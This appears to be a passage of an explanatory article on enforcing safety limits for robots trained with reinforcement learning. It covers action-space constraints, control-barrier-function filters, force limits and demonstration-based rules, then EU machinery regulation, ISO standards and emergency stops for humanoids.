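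In simulated air hockey and drone tasks, with 15 training runs for each method, the directional version learned faster and usually performed better at the end. Violations were close to zero with both versions, though the directional version sometimes had more early in training, when it allowed the robot to move more freely. Both versions have the same theoretical guarantee, which assumes a perfect model. In the seven-joint air hockey task, Magliano and colleagues note that faster movements can cause small violations because the model leaves out motor torque and the low-level controller.

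### Accelerations that leave a way out

Kiemel and Kröger also give every policy output a permitted meaning. The policy outputs a number $m$ between −1 and 1, which sets the joint's next acceleration within the range that avoids later violations:

$$a = a_{\min} + \frac{1+m}{2}\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min}).$$

If the permitted range for a joint's acceleration is −3 to 1 radians per second squared, a policy output of 0.5 produces an acceleration of zero. The policy can produce any acceleration within the range but none outside it.

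To find $a_{\max}$ for a position limit, the computer assumes that the joint will brake as hard as its acceleration and jerk limits allow, then solves for the acceleration that would make the joint stop at the position limit. It repeats the calculation for the other limits and keeps the smallest result. The calculation also accounts for the policy being able to choose a new acceleration only at fixed intervals. An existing motion library that assumed continuous control exceeded both position and speed limits at ten decisions a second.

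These exact limits reduced performance very little. In the task that rewarded fast movement, the trained arm reached 99% of the highest average speed possible within its limits when it made 240 decisions a second, and 96% when it made 20. Kiemel and Kröger also trained a simulated arm to balance a ball on a plate, then transferred the policy to a real arm without further corrections for model errors.

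### A filter for torque, speed and collisions

ATACOM and Kiemel and Kröger's method build the limits into the policy's action space. An engineer who already has a trained policy can instead add a filter to it. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built from control barrier functions, which restrict how quickly a robot may approach a limit. At each step, the filter calculates the torques that the policy's command would produce. It then looks for joint accelerations that satisfy all the limits on position, speed, torque and self-collision while changing the command as little as possible.

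For a speed limit, the rule for each joint is

$$\ddot q \le \lambda\,(\dot q_{\max} - \dot q).$$

With $\lambda = 10$, for example, a joint whose speed is 0.5 radians per second below its limit may accelerate at up to 5 radians per second squared, and a joint at its limit must not accelerate further.

The team first tried the filter on a Kinova arm with a publicly available policy trained without safety constraints. During normal reaching, the filter did not measurably change the movement. When the arm started from an unfamiliar pose, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered a safety shutdown, but with the filter the joint stayed within its range.

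The test on an H1 humanoid used a walking policy trained with Constraints as Terminations, which reduces future reward when a robot breaks a limit. Training included limits on joint position, torque and collisions between the ankles, but not on joint speed. The team ran two versions of the filter on the real robot and counted violations across all the joints. The versions differed in how they measured the change to the policy's command.

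| Violations per second | Trained policy alone | Filter minimizing torque change | Filter minimizing acceleration change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The policy often exceeded a torque limit it had been trained with, and the filter stopped this completely. On the real robot, the filter did little to reduce joint speed violations, and the version that minimized acceleration change made them slightly worse. In simulation, both versions removed all violations. The official model of the H1 differed in mass from the real robot by more than 8 kilograms, and the team's corrected model was still imperfect. The remaining violations are consistent with the theory, which caps how far a joint can exceed its speed limit when the model error is bounded.

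These results come from about a minute of walking in each condition. They compare a constraint-trained policy with and without a filter, so they don't show that an engineer could leave out the constraint training.

In a second simulated test, Muraccioli and colleagues commanded the humanoid to walk faster than it could manage. Without the filter, every trial ended when the robot exceeded a joint limit or hit itself, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, no trial ended this way, but the robot fell over in all of them after about 3 seconds. The filter had no rule about balance, and a robot can fall while staying within all its joint limits.

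On uneven ground, the filter sometimes found no command that met all the limits. For these cases, the team tried making the motors resist all movement or returning to the policy's command with the torque capped. Neither fallback keeps the mathematical guarantee, and neither clearly helped the robot stay up longer.

### Limiting force through approach speed

A hand-written rule that uses the current state of the low-level controller can control contact force much better than a fixed action limit. In *Closed-Form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule on a simulated arm that inserts pegs, meshes gears and threads nuts onto bolts.

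The learned planner sends a command $a$ for each direction 15 times a second. Within its normal range, the controller converts the command into a force

$$W = c + m\,a,$$

where $m$ depends on the controller's settings and $c$ also depends on the arm's position, speed and previous command. To keep the force between $-b$ and $b$, the command must satisfy

$$\frac{-b-c}{m} \le a \le \frac{b-c}{m}.$$

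Suppose $b$ is 3 newtons and $m$ is 10. The permitted commands range from −0.1 to 0.5 when $c$ is −2, and from −0.5 to 0.1 when $c$ is 2. A command of 0.4 is therefore acceptable in the first state but much too forceful in the second. If the planner's command is outside the current range, the computer moves it to the nearest end.

Because this rule limits how hard the arm pushes but not how hard it hits, Bagci and colleagues added a range of permitted approach speeds, which narrows as the parts get closer. In separate simulations, they measured how the impact force increases with speed. For peg insertion with a limit of 5 newtons, this led to a speed of about 10 millimetres per second at contact.

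Their main measure, SSR, is the percentage of episodes in which the robot completes the task and every recorded force at its wrist stays within the limit. On peg insertion, the full system had an SSR of 97.6%. Without the approach-speed rule, the SSR fell to 59.1%. A planner retrained without the rule completed the task in 99.2% of episodes, but its SSR was only 56.0%.

Bagci and colleagues also tried three algorithms that train a policy to stay within a cost budget. The table uses results from the study's main comparison to compare the best of these algorithms at the 5-newton limit with the action rules.

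| Task | SSR, best cost-budget algorithm | SSR, planner with action rules |
|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 25.2% | 98.1% |
| Gear meshing | 8.0% | 94.8% |
| Nut threading | 0.3% | 89.2% |

The action rules used the controller's exact settings, which changed from episode to episode, and this gave them an important advantage. When Bagci and colleagues gave them standard values instead, the SSR on peg insertion fell to 32.4%. A real robot may not provide all these settings, and the team has not yet tested the method on hardware. The recorded forces were also smoothed readings taken 15 times a second, so a brief spike might not count as a violation.

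### Rules built from one demonstration

Some hand-written rules need no model of forces. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSERL, which replaces the person who normally watches a robot during training and rescues it when it gets stuck. A person demonstrates the task once, keeping a safe distance from obstacles, and geometric rules then keep the robot near the demonstrated path.

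If the robot's hand is more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the path, the computer guides it back to within 5 millimetres of the nearest point. It does not intervene if the correction would pull the hand backwards, at an angle of more than 90 degrees to the path's direction. If the robot makes less than 5 millimetres of progress in 20 steps while near the object, the computer moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The rules switch off once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions.

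On two real robots, AutoSERL learned six tasks, including inserting a plug and opening a drawer, in 8 to 45 minutes each. The finished policies succeeded in all 50 test runs of every task with the rules switched off. An earlier method with 20 demonstrations and the same training time succeeded in at most 20 of 50. On five of the six tasks, AutoSERL was at least as fast as training with a human supervisor.

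The team measured task success and training time, but not contact forces or damage. Keeping to the path helps the hand avoid obstacles but does not limit how hard the robot presses. The recovery rule relies on a single demonstration, so it works badly for tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

### What certification requires

Anyone who sells a robot also has to show that its protective measures work. The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which will apply from 20 January 2027, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Its requirements define risk in terms of injury and damage to health, so a filter that stops an arm before it hits a person would count as a safety function, but a torque limit that only protects the gears probably would not.

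The EU's machinery regulation has a special category for safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure safety functions, and for machines with such systems built in. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must assess products in this category.

The wording does not ban learned safety functions or cover every robot with a learned policy. The category appears to include a learned filter that keeps updating itself, but not a learned policy that only performs the task while a hand-written filter ensures the safety function. It is less clear whether the category includes a network that an engineer trains once and then freezes, because the Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving".

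The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the machine's learning phase. Using a safety filter that becomes less restrictive as it gathers data, like the one in Dyna-SAuR, would require evidence that loosening it cannot create a hazard. Self-evolving machines must stay within a defined task and movement space, which is much easier to check if an engineer has written the boundaries down.

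The Regulation deals with wear mainly through maintenance. Parts must withstand the stresses of use, including fatigue, and the instructions must list the parts that wear and explain when to replace them. The Regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so it probably would not apply to a robot like the Open Ant.

The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, also has a new edition. In an interview for *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification* (Mehta, 2025), Maren Roush, a standards manager at the industry association A3, says the 2025 edition mostly clarifies existing requirements but lists more than 30 safety functions, compared with two or three in the 2012 document. It also requires a risk assessment, which Roush argues makes it usable for robots controlled by AI. The standard no longer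 describes a robot as "collaborative" by itself, because safety depends on the whole application. A robot that learns a new task may therefore need a new assessment even if its hardware and joint limits stay the same.

### The emergency stop

An emergency stop is a hand-written limit that lets a person stop the machine whatever its policy is doing. Cutting the power usually works well for an arm bolted to the floor because brakes hold its joints in place. But a humanoid needs its motors to balance, so cutting the power can make it fall.

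If cutting the power makes a humanoid robot fall, the fall itself can be dangerous. When the centre of mass of a 42-kilogram humanoid drops by 0.6 metres, the fall releases about 250 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 2.5 metres. Leaving the power on avoids an immediate fall, but the robot then depends on its balance controller, and a fault in that controller may be why someone pressed the stop button.

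The Regulation requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, to trigger protective movements. It does not have to cut the power immediately. A humanoid could, for example, crouch or sit down before its motors switch off. But if it is pressing someone against a wall, those extra seconds could make the injury worse. The best response depends on what the robot is doing and where people are, which a button cannot detect.

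A learned fall controller such as *SafeFall* could choose a gentler way to fall, but it would need power and might count as a machine-learning system that ensures a safety function. The Regulation also requires that a power failure not create a hazard, and software cannot make an unpowered robot sit down. For power failures, engineers have to rely on measures such as keeping people at a distance, supporting the robot from above, or making it lighter and softer.

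ISO is still preparing a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It lists the standard, ISO/CD 25785-1, as a committee draft under review. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a home. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

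### Combining the two

| | Learned constraint | Hand-written limit |
|---|---|---|
| Required knowledge | A cost, failure labels or demonstrations, with enough relevant data | A formula, a measurement of the state and usually a model of the robot |
| Time of enforcement | During training for a cost budget; at every step for a learned filter | At every step, from the first command |
| Guarantee | Usually statistical, for situations like those in the data | Exact if the model and measurements are right and a permitted command exists |
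| Typical failure | The robot mistakes an unfamiliar danger for a safe situation | The engineer left out a hazard or used a wrong model |
| Means of checking | Repeated trials, with new ones after retraining | Proofs, inspection of the formula and tests at its boundary |

Engineers can use both kinds of constraint on the same robot. In *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, Kiemel (2024) starts with the exact limits on joint position, speed, acceleration and jerk. Before each movement, a background simulation checks whether the robot could still brake afterwards without hitting itself or a fixed obstacle. If not, the robot brakes immediately. For robots with a stable base, this strictly prevented both kinds of collision.

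Braking does not always prevent a collision when obstacles move, so Kiemel trained a backup policy to move the robot out of the way and a network to estimate when to use it. The policy and network reduced collisions but did not prevent all of them. The joint limits still applied, so a bad risk estimate could cause a collision but could not overload a joint.

A hand-written rule can also include a learned term. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes a version of ATACOM in which a neural network estimates the distance to objects with complicated shapes. The engineer still chooses the minimum distance, and ATACOM enforces it. Liu and colleagues report that a mobile robot used this method to reach inside a shelf and to avoid a person while holding a cup upright. The reliability of the protection depends on the network's distance estimates.

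When a robot has several layers of protection, the hand-written limits should usually be the last check on a command. A learned filter may replace a dangerous command with one that exceeds a torque limit, and a hand-written limit can then correct it. However, that correction may also weaken a movement that the filter chose to prevent a fall. Engineers therefore have to test the layers together, and the policy may need to train with them in place. On gear meshing, Bagci and colleagues' planner had an SSR of 93.1% when it trained with the action rules, but only 55.3% when the rules were added after training.

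The policy can also come to depend on the last layer. The action rules changed the trained planner's movements in more than 94% of its decisions, and its SSR fell below 1% without them. Someone has to decide in advance which limits the robot may break when it cannot satisfy them all. Muraccioli and colleagues suggest prioritizing joint position and collision limits over torque and speed limits, so that a robot may briefly overload a motor to avoid hitting something.
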